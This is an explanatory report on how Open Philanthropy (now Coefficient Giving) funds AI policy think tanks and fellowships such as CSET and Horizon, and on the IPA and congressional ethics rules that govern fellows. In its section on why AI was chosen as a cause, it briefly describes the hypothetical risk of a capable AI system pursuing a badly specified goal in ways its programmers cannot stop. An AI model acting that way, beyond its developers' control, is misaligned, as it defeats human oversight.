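# Philanthropically funded think tanks and fellowships in US government AI policy

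## Who pays for these institutions, and why does government take their help?

Since 2019 a small group of American donors has paid for research centres and fellowships that supply Congress, federal agencies and the White House with analysis of artificial intelligence and with people who understand it. The main donor is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and gets most of its money from the couple Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Its grantees include Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Horizon Institute for Public Service, and RAND, a research institute that has advised the US military since the 1940s. Critics on the right and on the left object to the arrangement for different reasons.

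### The couple and the foundation

Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and later Asana, a workplace software company that he led until 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's biography, *Dustin Moskovitz*. He and Tuna, who are married, set up a private foundation called Good Ventures in San Francisco in 2011 (the date given in the OECD's *Development Co‑operation Profiles*). They have given away more than $5 billion through it. It has no staff, which is unusual for a foundation of that size. In *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Stanford PACS, the university's centre for the study of philanthropy, Tuna recalled that most people had advised the couple to focus on their passions, which did not get them very far. So they went to GiveWell, a nonprofit that looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, and built a research team with it that other donors could use too.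 That team became Open Philanthropy, which has been independent since June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017).

Open Philanthropy's staff choose causes, investigate applicants and recommend grants. When a news story reports that Open Philanthropy funded something, the money usually came from Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists several bodies that award the grants: the Good Ventures Foundation, donor-advised funds (charitable accounts whose holders recommend where the money goes), a public charity, and a "social welfare organization" under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, which can lobby much more freely than a charity can. Most of the staff work for two other bodies that make no grants. Tuna chairs the boards of both, and Moskovitz sits on them.

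The change of name had to do with other donors. Coefficient Giving (2025) announced on 18 November that it wanted to help many more of them find things to fund, and it turned its programme areas into funds that outsiders can join. Most of the money still comes from the couple. The organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025, of which more than $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Good Ventures therefore provided roughly four-fifths of the total. The couple also covered the organisation's operating costs, according to Open Philanthropy's *Governance*, which predates the new name.

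Fortunes made in AI could shift the balance. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects them to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) notes that this projection comes from the organisation's own modelling and depends on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public.

### Effective altruism

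Open Philanthropy has long-standing ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund whatever does the most good. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. Effective altruists compare causes by how much good each dollar does, and their early priorities were malaria prevention and farm animal welfare. Their interest in AI came later, and Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, connects it particularly with "longtermists", who hold that protecting future generations from catastrophe should be a top priority. The movement has no leader, but for a time its best-known figure was Sam Bankman-Fried,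 founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose fraud conviction hurt the movement badly.

People disagree about how much of effective altruism is now about AI. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that global health has received much more money than AI for many years (eNCA, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026). He was speaking of the whole movement. For its largest funder, the gap was already small in 2024, when Good Ventures provided $203.4 million for international development, by the OECD's count, and Open Philanthropy committed $168 million to AI safety. Funding for both causes has since grown. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) announced new backing from Coefficient Giving in July 2026, and the funder's AI commitments for the same year are on track to exceed $1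 billion.

### Why AI, and which of its risks

Open Philanthropy judges possible causes by their importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little philanthropic money it already attracts) and tractability (how much progress new money could buy). Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the organisation, applied these criteria to AI in 2016.

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined "transformative AI" as any future AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky put the chance of such AI within 20 years at 10% or more and described two ways it could cause a global catastrophe. Authoritarians, terrorists or others seeking power could misuse it, or a highly capable system could pursue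 a goal that its programmers had specified badly, in ways they could neither foresee nor easily stop. Karnofsky thought the second kind of catastrophe fairly unlikely. But the organisation was working with expected values, which multiply the size of an outcome by its probability, so a small chance of an enormous loss can outrank a near-certain smaller one. The probabilities are guesses, which is the method's weakness, and Karnofsky called much of the reasoning "highly debatable".

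Much of the later quarrel about these institutions goes back to the distinction between catastrophic risk and present harms. Catastrophic risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death, loss of human control or human extinction. Present harms are the damage done by AI systems already in use, such as bias, loss of privacy and misinformation. In his essay, Karnofsky named surveillance and automation as things the organisation might help with, but he gave lower priority to job losses and inequality because they would probably come gradually, do less extreme damage and attract more attention from others. This ranking persists in Coefficient Giving's call for proposals on AI governance, which excludes work without "likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI", so a researcher who wants to study biased hiring software for its own sake has to look for money elsewhere.

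Karnofsky's biggest doubt was about tractability, because transformative AI might be more than a century away and work on so distant a technology could easily be futile. He answered that philanthropy is good at patiently supporting institutions and fields, which take years to grow and may be useful whatever form the technology takes. This reasoning leads fairly directly to funding think tanks and fellowships. He also worried that publicity about the risks could encourage inaccurate reporting and, through it, premature or counterproductive regulation, though opponents now describe the effort his document founded as a campaign for regulation.

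Choosing policies to support proved harder than choosing the cause. Luke Muehlhauser worked on the organisation's grants for AI governance, meaning the laws, norms and institutions that shape how AI affects society. In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, written while Joe Biden was president-elect, he admitted that the staff often could not tell whether a policy would help or hurt. Tighter regulation in the US and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might hand the lead to countries with lower safety standards. He called this "sign uncertainty". It matters to a funder because possible harm lowers a grant's expected benefit. If a hypothetical $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, its expected benefit is 40 units, at $25,000 each. If it also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected benefit falls to 20 units,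 at $50,000 each.

A funder in that position has reason to prefer research, training and career support to campaigns for particular bills, and Muehlhauser's list of priorities leaned that way. But influencing government was also a stated aim from early on. His list included advocacy for goals that the staff had come to believe in, and he described the purpose of some grants as "practice and influence", to improve the odds that governments and companies adopt good ideas.

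Coefficient Giving's funding grew from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, and the organisation committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. It says it is giving more because transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and the people who expected this early on look increasingly correct. These totals cover technical safety research, security and building the field, so they do not measure spending in Washington. However, the organisation recently hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work there.

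### Three routes from a donor to a government office

Besides lobbying, a donor who cares about government AI policy can fund research, fund people, or give an established institute unrestricted money.

Funding research is the most familiar of these. The donor supports a centre that publishes papers and briefs officials, who read the work or ignore it. CSET, which opened at Georgetown in 2019, is the main example. Funding people brings the money closer to government decisions, because the donor pays the salary of someone whose daily work is directed by a congressional office or agency. Horizon has trained and paid such fellows since 2022. A donor who gives discretionary money, as with the grants to RAND, gives up some control over the choice of projects but gains the standing of an institute that government already trusts.

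These routes overlap in practice. The precedent that Muehlhauser chose combined foundation money, a research report, a private introduction and an outside expert's help in drafting a law. In 1991, as the Soviet Union broke up, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on nuclear proliferation. The task force produced a report by Ash Carter and others on the security of the Soviet arsenal, and the president of the Carnegie foundation arranged for them to present their findings to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Carter then helped to draft the legislation that the two senators introduced, and the resulting programme had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 nuclear warheads by 2013. Muehlhauser offered this example only as proof that technology policy can have very large effects. Because a funder picked it as the best case available, it is little evidence of how often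 such projects succeed.

### Why Congress is short of technical staff

Congress set up its own technology think tank, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1974 to give members independent analysis of scientific questions, on subjects from acid rain to the accuracy of polygraph tests. It closed the office in 1995, when Newt Gingrich was Speaker of the House. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026), which advocates bringing the office back, attributes the closure to conservative hostility to independent expertise. Republican leaders at the time presented it as a budget cut. Members lost a source of technical advice that did not depend on industry, while industry offers them plenty of its own. According to a figure Moran cites, six of the largest technology companies together now employ more than 350 lobbyists, or one for every 1.5 members of Congress.

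The gap is hard to close through ordinary hiring because AI companies pay so much. Some of the people Coefficient Giving tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year in safety jobs at the big AI companies. The organisation has a billion dollars a year to give away, but it does not expect to match those salaries. A rank-and-file member of Congress earned $174,000 in 2025.

Each member of Congress has a personal office, whose staff must cover every subject the member votes on. Committees have separate staffs, who specialise in whatever falls under the committee's authority. In *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign ...*, written for the newsletter *Transformer*, Irwin (2026) says that technical knowledge usually comes from the committees. Their staff prepare briefings for committee members, whose personal staff then interpret the material and fit it to each member's priorities.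 The majority party hires most of the committee staff, so a change of control in the House also changes who selects the committees' few AI specialists.

In October 2026, Irwin found that no staffer employed directly by a House member appeared to work only on AI. In almost every personal office, AI was one topic in a staffer's portfolio. The finding doesn't cover committee staff, the Senate, or fellows paid by outside bodies.

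The prospective exception was the office of Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, who was recruiting a fellow to work only on AI in the Congress that begins in January 2027. Moran had introduced a bill in June requiring frontier AI companies to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches, and had co-sponsored another in July requiring them to keep the ability to shut their models down. Yet he sits on none of the committees that handle major AI legislation. One of his committees, the select committee on China, has technology specialists but cannot amend a bill or send it to the House floor. So even a member who is among the most active in the House on AI can have very little expert help.

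A fellow in a personal office serves one member and may be the only person there with time to read a technical report. A committee fellow works alongside specialists, deals more closely with the text of bills, and briefs many members at once.

### Filling a gap or buying influence

Hardly anyone in this dispute denies the shortage, but they disagree about who should fill it. Tuna told Stanford PACS that companies have very strong commercial reasons to make AI more capable and no comparable reasons to make it safe, and that philanthropy can help close the gap. She said this includes supporting think tanks and a supply of people to work on AI safety and governance in government and elsewhere. On this view, the grants give officials a source of advice other than the companies they may have to regulate.

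Critics say the same grants let private money set public priorities. Mizell (2026), in *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*, reported the accusation that Moskovitz's network is fuelling a coordinated campaign of "AI doomerism" to shape policy. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" whose regulations would handicap the United States against its competitors. From the left, Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argues that Silicon Valley's elite took up effective altruism because it justified their hoarding of wealth and the oligarchy they wanted to build. Max Moran proposes that Congress fix the shortage itself by rebuilding the expertise it gave up in 1995.

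Supporters say this funding fills a gap in government expertise, and opponents say it buys influence. The same grant can do both, because a single well-informed outsider can make a large difference in an office that lacks expertise.

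## How can a nonprofit lawfully pay someone who works in a government office?

Private donors generally may not pay the salaries of US government staff. Section 209 of the federal criminal code forbids executive branch officials to accept a private salary for their government work and forbids anyone to pay them one. It does not cover Congress, but the House and Senate each have a rule against private subsidies for official business. A fellow on a nonprofit's payroll therefore needs an exception, which depends on where the fellow works. For an agency, it is usually the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA), a 1970 law on temporary assignments, while for a congressional office it is an allowance for educational fellowships in the House and Senate ethics rules.

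Newspapers have confused these two exceptions. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that the IPA lets nonprofits like Horizon pay fellows "working on Capitol Hill or in the federal government", and the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later made the same claim. They are wrong about Capitol Hill. The Act covers assignments to a "Federal agency", which the U.S. Code defines as executive agencies, military departments, the courts, and some bodies that serve Congress, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office. The list doesn't include the House, the Senate, their committees, or members' offices. It does include "such other similar agencies" as the government's personnel office may approve, but it would take a strained reading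 to count a senator's office as one. A nonprofit could therefore use the Act to lend an AI researcher to the Congressional Research Service, which is part of the Library of Congress, but not to a senator.

The mistake matters because the two sets of rules differ in scope and enforcement. The laws for fellows in agencies deal mostly with money and carry criminal penalties. The rules for fellows in Congress cover more, arguably including a funder's policy interests, but the House and Senate rely largely on the host member to apply them.

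### Lending an employee to an agency

Congress wrote the IPA mainly to let federal, state and local governments exchange staff. According to Go Government's *IPA Guidebook 2021* (2022), most agencies were using it by 1975 to bring in people from universities and nonprofits, although Congress did not add nonprofits to the statute as a separate category until 1978.

A university qualifies as a lender of staff without special approval, so Georgetown can lend a CSET researcher to the Pentagon. The same is true of a federally funded research and development center, which is a research institute that the government funds and an outside organisation runs. RAND runs several. Any other nonprofit has to show that one of its principal functions is to offer advice, research, education or similar services "to governments or universities concerned with public management".

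The agency that wants the person decides whether the nonprofit passes this test. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006), the nonprofit submits its articles of incorporation, its bylaws, proof of its tax status and any other evidence about what it does. A nonprofit that fails can ask the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel office, to reconsider. One that passes keeps its certification permanently and can use it with other agencies, though another agency may ask to see the papers again, according to OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*. The test concerns the organisation's activities, and the nonprofit does not have to submit a list of donors.

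The regulations also require the person to have worked for the lending organization "in a career position" for at least 90 days before the assignment starts, and OPM advises that the written agreement should guarantee a return to the old job or a comparable one. These conditions are harder to meet for a fellowship that recruits people in order to place them than for a university that lends a professor, because the fellow may have no earlier job at the nonprofit to return to.

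OPM also tells agencies not to offer permanent posts to people on assignment, and says the programme is not a way to change careers. But a permanent post would be a success for a fellowship meant to bring technical people into government. That aim does not make its placements unlawful, because the nonprofit can employ fellows for three months before lending them and can give them continuing jobs, and the advice about career changes is guidance with no counterpart in the statute. Still, Congress designed the Act for borrowing staff, and these fellowships use it partly for recruitment.

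An assignment can last up to two years, and the agency can extend it by up to two more. After four continuous years, the person must return to the lending organization for at least 12 months before starting another assignment. Assignments separated by a break of 60 days or less count as continuous.

The agency can cover all, some or none of the cost. OPM suggests that whoever benefits most should pay the larger share, unless the organization lending the person cannot afford it. The agency can either give the person a temporary appointment or take the person "on detail". An appointee becomes a federal employee for the period and is entitled to federal pay. A detailee remains the nonprofit's employee, and the nonprofit keeps paying the salary, which the agency may or may not reimburse. If it doesn't, a donor's grant can pay for a full-time worker at the Commerce Department.

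The lender keeps a role after the assignment begins. Under the U.S. Code, the work must be of "mutual concern" to the agency and the lender, and the head of the agency must determine that it will benefit both. The statute leaves the supervision of a detailee to an agreement between the agency and the lender. Either side can end the assignment at any time, and it ends automatically if the lender stops employing the person. The agency ordinarily directs the daily work, but a nonprofit that disliked what its detailee was doing could lawfully recall the detailee.

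### Which conflict-of-interest laws apply in an agency

One subsection of the U.S. Code treats detailees under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) as federal employees for the purposes of section 209, which bans private salaries for government work, but also lets the agency leave the whole salary to the lender. These provisions are consistent only if the ban allows the salary that the IPA permits and prohibits anything on top of it, such as a donor's bonus for the same work. Section 209 explicitly exempts salaries that private firms pay to employees they lend to agencies under a separate chapter of the Code. It has no explicit exemption for the IPA, so nonprofits' permission to pay detailees rests on the wording of the Act itself.

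Section 209 also exempts officials who serve without pay and "special Government employees", temporary experts whom an agency expects to work no more than 130 days in a year. Someone on a private payroll can therefore advise an agency without an IPA agreement.

Section 208 of the same title bars officials from taking part in a matter that affects their own finances, those of their close family, or those of an organisation they work for. A detailee still works for the nonprofit, so the bar covers the nonprofit's finances too. For instance, the detailee could not help decide whether the agency should give the nonprofit a contract.

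Section 208 covers only financial interests, so a foundation's opinion about how the government should regulate AI does not count. Nor do the finances of a nonprofit's donors count merely because they are donors. If a foundation funds a nonprofit that pays a detailee who drafts AI rules, the statute covers the rules' effect on the nonprofit's income but not their effect on shares the foundation's founder owns. Whether the founders of these foundations stand to gain is therefore a separate question from whether their fellows break this law.

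Other statutes bar detailees from representing private parties before the government and from disclosing confidential information. Detailees are also subject to the limits on federal employees' political activity and to the agency's own standards of conduct. OPM allows an assignee to lead a project and hand out work, but not to rate, reward or discipline federal staff.

### Congress's exception for education

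The House adopted its rule against private subsidies in March 1977. According to the House Ethics Manual's *Guidance on Intern, Volunteer, and Fellow Programs* (2022), the commission behind the rule had concluded that neither private corporations nor anyone else should pay for the House's official business. A House ethics committee then decided that donated labour was no different from donated money. It made an exception for fellowships that are "primarily of educational benefit to the individual" and give no undue advantage to special interests. The Senate's rule has a similar exception.

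Legally, a congressional fellow is there mainly to learn, and may do real work as long as learning remains the main purpose. But offices take fellows because they need the help. *The Insidious (and Totally Legal?) Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress*, an investigation by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, cites a fellow who said they were in great demand because fellows look to an office like "a year's worth of free work from some very competent people". In the Senate, the senator who receives this free work also judges whether learning remains the fellowship's main purpose.

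Under the House Ethics Manual's *Volunteers, Interns, Fellows, and Detailees* (2022), a House office should not give fellows any duty that brings a "direct or indirect benefit" to their sponsor or employer, beyond what the fellows learn. This is almost the reverse of the IPA, which requires a benefit to the lender. In the manual's example, the House Science Committee may accept a scientist for a year while she is on a drug company's payroll, provided that she does not work on legislation that will directly benefit the company. The example is laxer than the rule, which also covers indirect benefits. Members may choose which of a programme's fellows they want, but they may not raise money for a programme that places fellows in their own offices.

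The manual requires paid fellows to obey the same standards as House staff, but acknowledges that the House technically cannot enforce its rules against people it does not employ. It recommends that members ask fellows to agree to behave creditably. The member bears the risk of a violation. In the 106th Congress (1999 to 2000), the ethics committee found a significant violation by a member whose former chief of staff kept managing the member's schedule for 18 months after resigning. She was not a fellow, but the case fell under the same ban on private support.

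The Senate requires more in writing than the House does. Rule XLI in the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress* bars a Senate office from using anyone's full-time services for more than 90 days in a calendar year unless that person is a government employee or agrees in writing to follow the Senate Code of Official Conduct. The Code then applies to the fellow as if the Senate were paying the outside salary. The fellow's supervisor must also report who is paying and how much, which the House does not require.

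The Senate bars fellows from working on issues related to their funder's interest, but its guidance varies on which fellows this covers. The main text of the Senate Select Committee on Ethics' *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts* applies the restriction to fellows whose money comes primarily from "a single company, individual, or industry". An answer to a common question on the same page applies it to any fellowship that an outside entity funds, with no mention of a single source. A programme with many unrelated donors might therefore be exempt under the main text but restricted under the answer.

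Neither passage defines an "interest", and what a philanthropically funded AI fellow may work on depends largely on the definition. A drug company has an obvious financial interest in drug prices, whereas a foundation that makes grants to reduce catastrophic risk from AI has nothing to sell but is plainly interested in AI policy. If that kind of interest counts, a Senate fellow who depends on the foundation's money could not work on AI policy, which would defeat the purpose of the fellowship. If only financial interests count, the fellow can help draft AI bills.

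Tim Stretton, who directs POGO's work on congressional oversight, takes the broad view. He told Politico that fellows should not work on issues where their funders have specific policy interests. Senate offices have evidently taken a narrower view. In 2023, three senators leading the chamber's work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Stretton's view fits the wording of the guidance better, but it conflicts with long practice, because it would also stop a professional society's fellow from working in the society's field. The ethics committee could settle the matter, and it encourages staff to seek its advice on particular cases.

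The Senate's guidance allows staff to accept research, advice and even legislative language from outside organisations, as long as staff do not direct those organisations to do Senate work. An organisation can therefore offer a senator a draft bill without funding a fellowship. A fellow is valuable because he or she is in the office every day and can advise on whose draft to use.

### One fellow's two years

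In a hypothetical case that illustrates these rules, an AI policy nonprofit hires an engineer, Elena, at $110,000 a year. Most of the nonprofit's money comes from one foundation, which publicly favours licensing for the most advanced AI models. Elena spends 2027 in a senator's office and 2028 at the Commerce Department.

Before the fellow starts, the senator has to decide that the fellowship is primarily educational. In January the fellow signs Form 41.4, her promise to follow the Senate's code of conduct, because she will work full time for more than 90 days. The senator's office files Form 41.6, which gives the source and amount of her pay, and files it again every quarter and when she leaves. Her salary is below the level at which a Senate fellow must disclose personal finances ($150,160 in 2025). Section 209 does not apply to her this year, so the nonprofit commits no crime by paying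 her.

In March the senator asks her to explain a technical report on how companies test their models, which is the kind of work the fellowship is for. In May the office considers a bill to create grants for AI policy nonprofits, and she has to stay out of it because her employer could gain. In June the office receives a bill that would require AI developers to obtain licences. Her employer would earn nothing from it, but the foundation that funds her salary wants it to pass. She may not work on the bill at all under Stretton's reading, but she may help write it under the reading that offices seem to use. Her safest course is to ask the ethics committee.

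She leaves the Senate in December. The IPA never applied to her, so the year does not count towards its four-year limit.

In January 2028 it does apply. The Commerce Department has to certify the nonprofit or accept another agency's certification. Elena has been on the nonprofit's payroll for a year, well over the required 90 days, but the department also has to be satisfied that she holds a career position, not a job that exists only for the fellowship. She, the nonprofit and the department then sign an agreement that covers her duties, pay, supervision and the conflict-of-interest laws that apply to her.

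The department takes her on detail, without reimbursing the nonprofit, in a post whose duties would normally earn $125,000. The nonprofit keeps paying her $110,000, and the department must pay the remaining $15,000. If the foundation sent her a bonus for her work there, she and the foundation would risk prosecution under section 209. If she owned a large block of shares in a chipmaker, section 208 would bar her from working on export rules that affect the company. Section 208 would also bar her from taking part in any decision about a contract for her nonprofit.

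Then her new boss asks her to help draft a licensing rule for advanced AI. The foundation still favours licensing, but section 208 does not bar her from helping, because neither she nor her employer has a financial interest in the rule. She can now do policy work that was arguably off limits in the Senate, even though she has moved to the branch with the stricter criminal law. The department's ethics officials could still ask her to recuse herself under the department's own standards of conduct.

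By autumn the department wants to keep her. It can extend the detail in stages to the end of 2031. OPM's guidance says the department should not offer her a permanent post while she is on assignment. If the nonprofit closes or dismisses her, the assignment ends immediately.

### Is the practice unusual?

Outside organisations have paid people to work in Congress for decades. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a large scientific society, has run congressional fellowships since 1973. IEEE-USA, which represents American engineers, has placed fellows since 1974, and POGO counted 87 people on IEEE-USA's list of congressional alumni. The Congressional Research Service's *Internships in Congressional Offices* describes pay from an employer, professional association or other organisation as common among fellows. When Politico asked about Horizon, its director, Remco Zwetsloot,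 and a spokesman for Open Philanthropy pointed to AAAS and TechCongress, another nonprofit.

The practice may be less common in agencies than its critics suppose. OPM calls it a "myth" that IPA assignments are popular and widely used, and complains that agencies neglect the program.

Fellowships still raise conflicts of interest despite their long use. POGO reviewed the 2,014 reports on fellows on file at the Senate in April 2016 and found several cases that troubled it. Peter Winokur spent almost four years in Senator Harry Reid's office on a $120,000 salary from IEEE-USA, working on energy legislation that resembled IEEE-USA's published positions. UT-Battelle, the contractor that runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory, paid a fellow $168,000 a year to work for Senator Lamar Alexander while Alexander was leading an effort to exempt the Energy Department's laboratories from a law on IT spending.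 POGO did not show that the fellow had worked on the exemption, and described the case as an appearance of conflict and a potential violation. Sandia, another of the laboratories, told POGO that its fellows never work on issues that affect the laboratories. POGO asked for more scrutiny and better reporting, but did not want Congress to abolish fellowships.

AAAS addresses the problem by dividing the work. For many of its congressional fellowships, separate scientific societies choose and pay the fellows, and AAAS helps the fellows find a congressional office. Cynthia Robinson, who directed the programme, told POGO that fellows "have to be free agents" and that sponsors can have no say in what they do. The arrangement also spreads influence, because societies of chemists, psychologists and engineers each sponsor a few fellows and no single donor pays for them all. A fellow may still agree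 with the sponsor. One IEEE-USA fellow in Senator Robert Casey's office worked on charging stations for clean vehicles, which IEEE-USA supported, but he had wanted to work on climate policy before he applied.

TechCongress is closer to Horizon in purpose. Moore (2021), in *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress*, described it as a startup nonprofit that places computer scientists, engineers and other technologists as policy advisers to members of Congress. Philanthropic donors fund it. Because it covers technology in general, from privacy to procurement, it is harder to attribute an interest in one policy area to the programme as a whole.

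Placements supported by Eric Schmidt's money are the nearest precedent in the executive branch. Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, funded the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that used the IPA to place people in federal agencies. In March 2022, Alex Thompson reported in Politico that Schmidt's philanthropy had indirectly paid staff of the White House science office, and that the office's general counsel had raised concerns about conflicts of interest. Schmidt had large investments in AI companies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was using "the same playbook" and planting people in various places with appropriate funding.

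In 2023, AAAS set up a special group of six AI fellows for Congress with backing from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. All five companies had a commercial stake in AI legislation, which is more clearly an interest than a belief is. The Senate's guidance refers to money from a single "industry" as well as a single company, so AI companies can't avoid the restriction merely by pooling their money. Whether it applied to these fellows depends on how much of their funding came from the companies, and on whether passing the money through AAAS makes a difference. The guidance does not address the second point.

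| Programme | Who provides the money | Who selects the fellows | Ethics terms | Who controls the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAS congressional fellowships (since 1973) | Mostly scientific and engineering societies, each for its own fellows; AAAS also sponsors some | The sponsoring society; the congressional office decides whom to accept | House or Senate fellowship rules; AAAS excludes sponsors from directing the work | The congressional office |
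| TechCongress | Philanthropic donors, through the nonprofit | TechCongress; the congressional office decides whom to accept | House or Senate fellowship rules | The congressional office |
| Schmidt-backed placements through the Federation of American Scientists | Schmidt's philanthropy, among other donors | The Federation and the agency, which must agree to each assignment | IPA agreement; federal conflict-of-interest statutes, including sections 208 and 209 | The agency, under the written agreement |
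| AAAS's AI fellows in Congress (2023) | AAAS, with backing from five technology companies | AAAS; the congressional office decides whom to accept | House or Senate fellowship rules; AAAS excludes sponsors from directing the work | The congressional office |

In every row, the office or agency that receives the fellow formally controls the work, but the funding differs. A learned society that sponsors one or two fellows a year can hardly shape a whole area of policy, even if its fellows share all its views. A donor has a better chance if it provides most of the money for a group of fellows who all work on the same subject in the offices writing the main bills on it. The rules in both branches apply to each fellow separately, and none limits how many fellows a single donor may pay for.

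## How did CSET come to supply analysis and officials?

Although CSET is a think tank rather than a fellowship, its founding director and several of its researchers were working in the White House two years after it opened. Open Philanthropy, its main donor, had hoped for something like this. In January 2019 it recommended $55 million over five years for Georgetown University to start the centre. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* lists the centre's main goals as assessing technology in other countries, writing and briefing for officials, and preparing staff and students for "key roles within the policy community".

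Much of the bet was on Jason Matheny, who had directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies. He also sat on a commission on AI and national security that Congress had created in 2018, and had worked for years in global health. Open Philanthropy's staff asked people in defence and intelligence about him and concluded that he was well respected in both fields. They also believed that he broadly shared their interest in doing as much good as possible for the money.

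Most of CSET's founding team came from government and universities. William Hannas had been a senior China analyst at the CIA, Dewey Murdick had been a chief analyst at the Department of Homeland Security, and Ben Buchanan taught at Georgetown and had written a book on cybersecurity. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, had worked at Open Philanthropy.

Open Philanthropy justified the grant by the dangers of AI rather than by competition with China. It drew on *Technology Roulette*, a report by Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, and agreed with him that security officials often mistake technological superiority for safety. A country can be ahead in AI and still suffer an accident or start an arms race. Open Philanthropy thought a single-minded pursuit of superiority could make such dangers much worse, and it hoped that better advice would make officials take them seriously.

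Open Philanthropy also listed ways the grant could go wrong. It might be too early to give useful advice, and the centre might cause the premature regulation that Karnofsky had worried about in 2016. Open Philanthropy would also have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He left for the White House in March 2021 and Murdick took over, and five months later Open Philanthropy gave the centre more money.

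### How much of the money comes from one donor?

In August 2021 CSET announced a $42 million increase in funding. Open Philanthropy reports two corresponding grants, $38.92 million for general support and $3.33 million for a study of biological research that could also be put to harmful use. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) puts the total for 2019 to 2021 at $97 million, but that leaves out an $8 million grant from January 2021. With it, the four grants from those years total $105.25 million.

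Open Philanthropy's present share is harder to establish, because CSET lists its donors by size band and does not say how much of its budget each donor covers. CSET's *Funding Policy* lists Open Philanthropy as the only donor above $10 million. Six others have given between $1 million and $10 million, including Google.org (Google's charitable arm), the Musk Foundation and the Hewlett Foundation. If the four grants are all that Open Philanthropy has given, the bands imply it has supplied roughly 60% to 90% of the listed gifts since 2019.

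Open Philanthropy apparently gave CSET no new money in 2025. CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) thanks that year's donors, and neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient Giving is among them. The largest donors were Google.org and an individual, Craig Falls, who each gave $1 million or more. Open Philanthropy's 2021 money may still have covered much of the centre's spending in 2025, since The Hoya's *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025* reported that it would last until then. The share of the 2025 budget that it covered is unknown.

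CSET announced in its *2023 Annual Report* that it would diversify its funding. Doing so reduces its dependence on one foundation but brings in companies with a commercial stake in AI policy. Nvidia gave less than $15,000 in 2025. The United States restricts exports of Nvidia's best chips, partly for reasons that CSET researchers set out. Google.org's gift is large enough to raise a more serious concern about a conflict of interest.

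### What the centre does all day

By August 2021 CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published more than 120 reports. Murdick said its funding let researchers pursue the most important topics without being tied to short-term deliverables. Some topics come from officials' requests for help, and staff propose the others.

The centre specialises in building datasets that a congressional office could not assemble itself. Its Map of Science groups research papers into clusters to show which fields are active. The Supply Chain Explorer covers the making of computer chips and shows where China has caught up and where the United States still leads. PATHWISE tracks where people train for jobs in AI and cybersecurity and where employers need them. CSET also translates Chinese documents into English.

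A September 2025 report illustrates how the data reach officials. Researchers examined nearly 3,000 AI-related contract awards to identify the Chinese military's suppliers, and found newer vendors alongside the traditional state-owned contractors. The *Wall Street Journal* was the first to report the findings. CSET then held a conference where John Moolenaar, chairman of the House select committee on China, gave the keynote. By CSET's own account, the report also informed congressional oversight of chip exports to China.

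CSET also uses more formal channels. Toner testified to a House Judiciary subcommittee in 2025 about protecting AI companies' trade secrets, and to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026 about Chinese theft of American innovation. Hannas testified to the Senate's small business committee. CSET has also answered a request for comments from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that controls exports.

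### Testing the claim of independence

Tessa Baker, a CSET spokeswoman, told Politico in 2023 that the centre keeps "complete and independent discretion" over its projects and recommendations. Its written policy requires staff to declare outside interests in a register, which CSET reviews regularly, and to withdraw from projects where necessary. These rules cover employees' conflicts of interest but not the whole centre's dependence on one donor.

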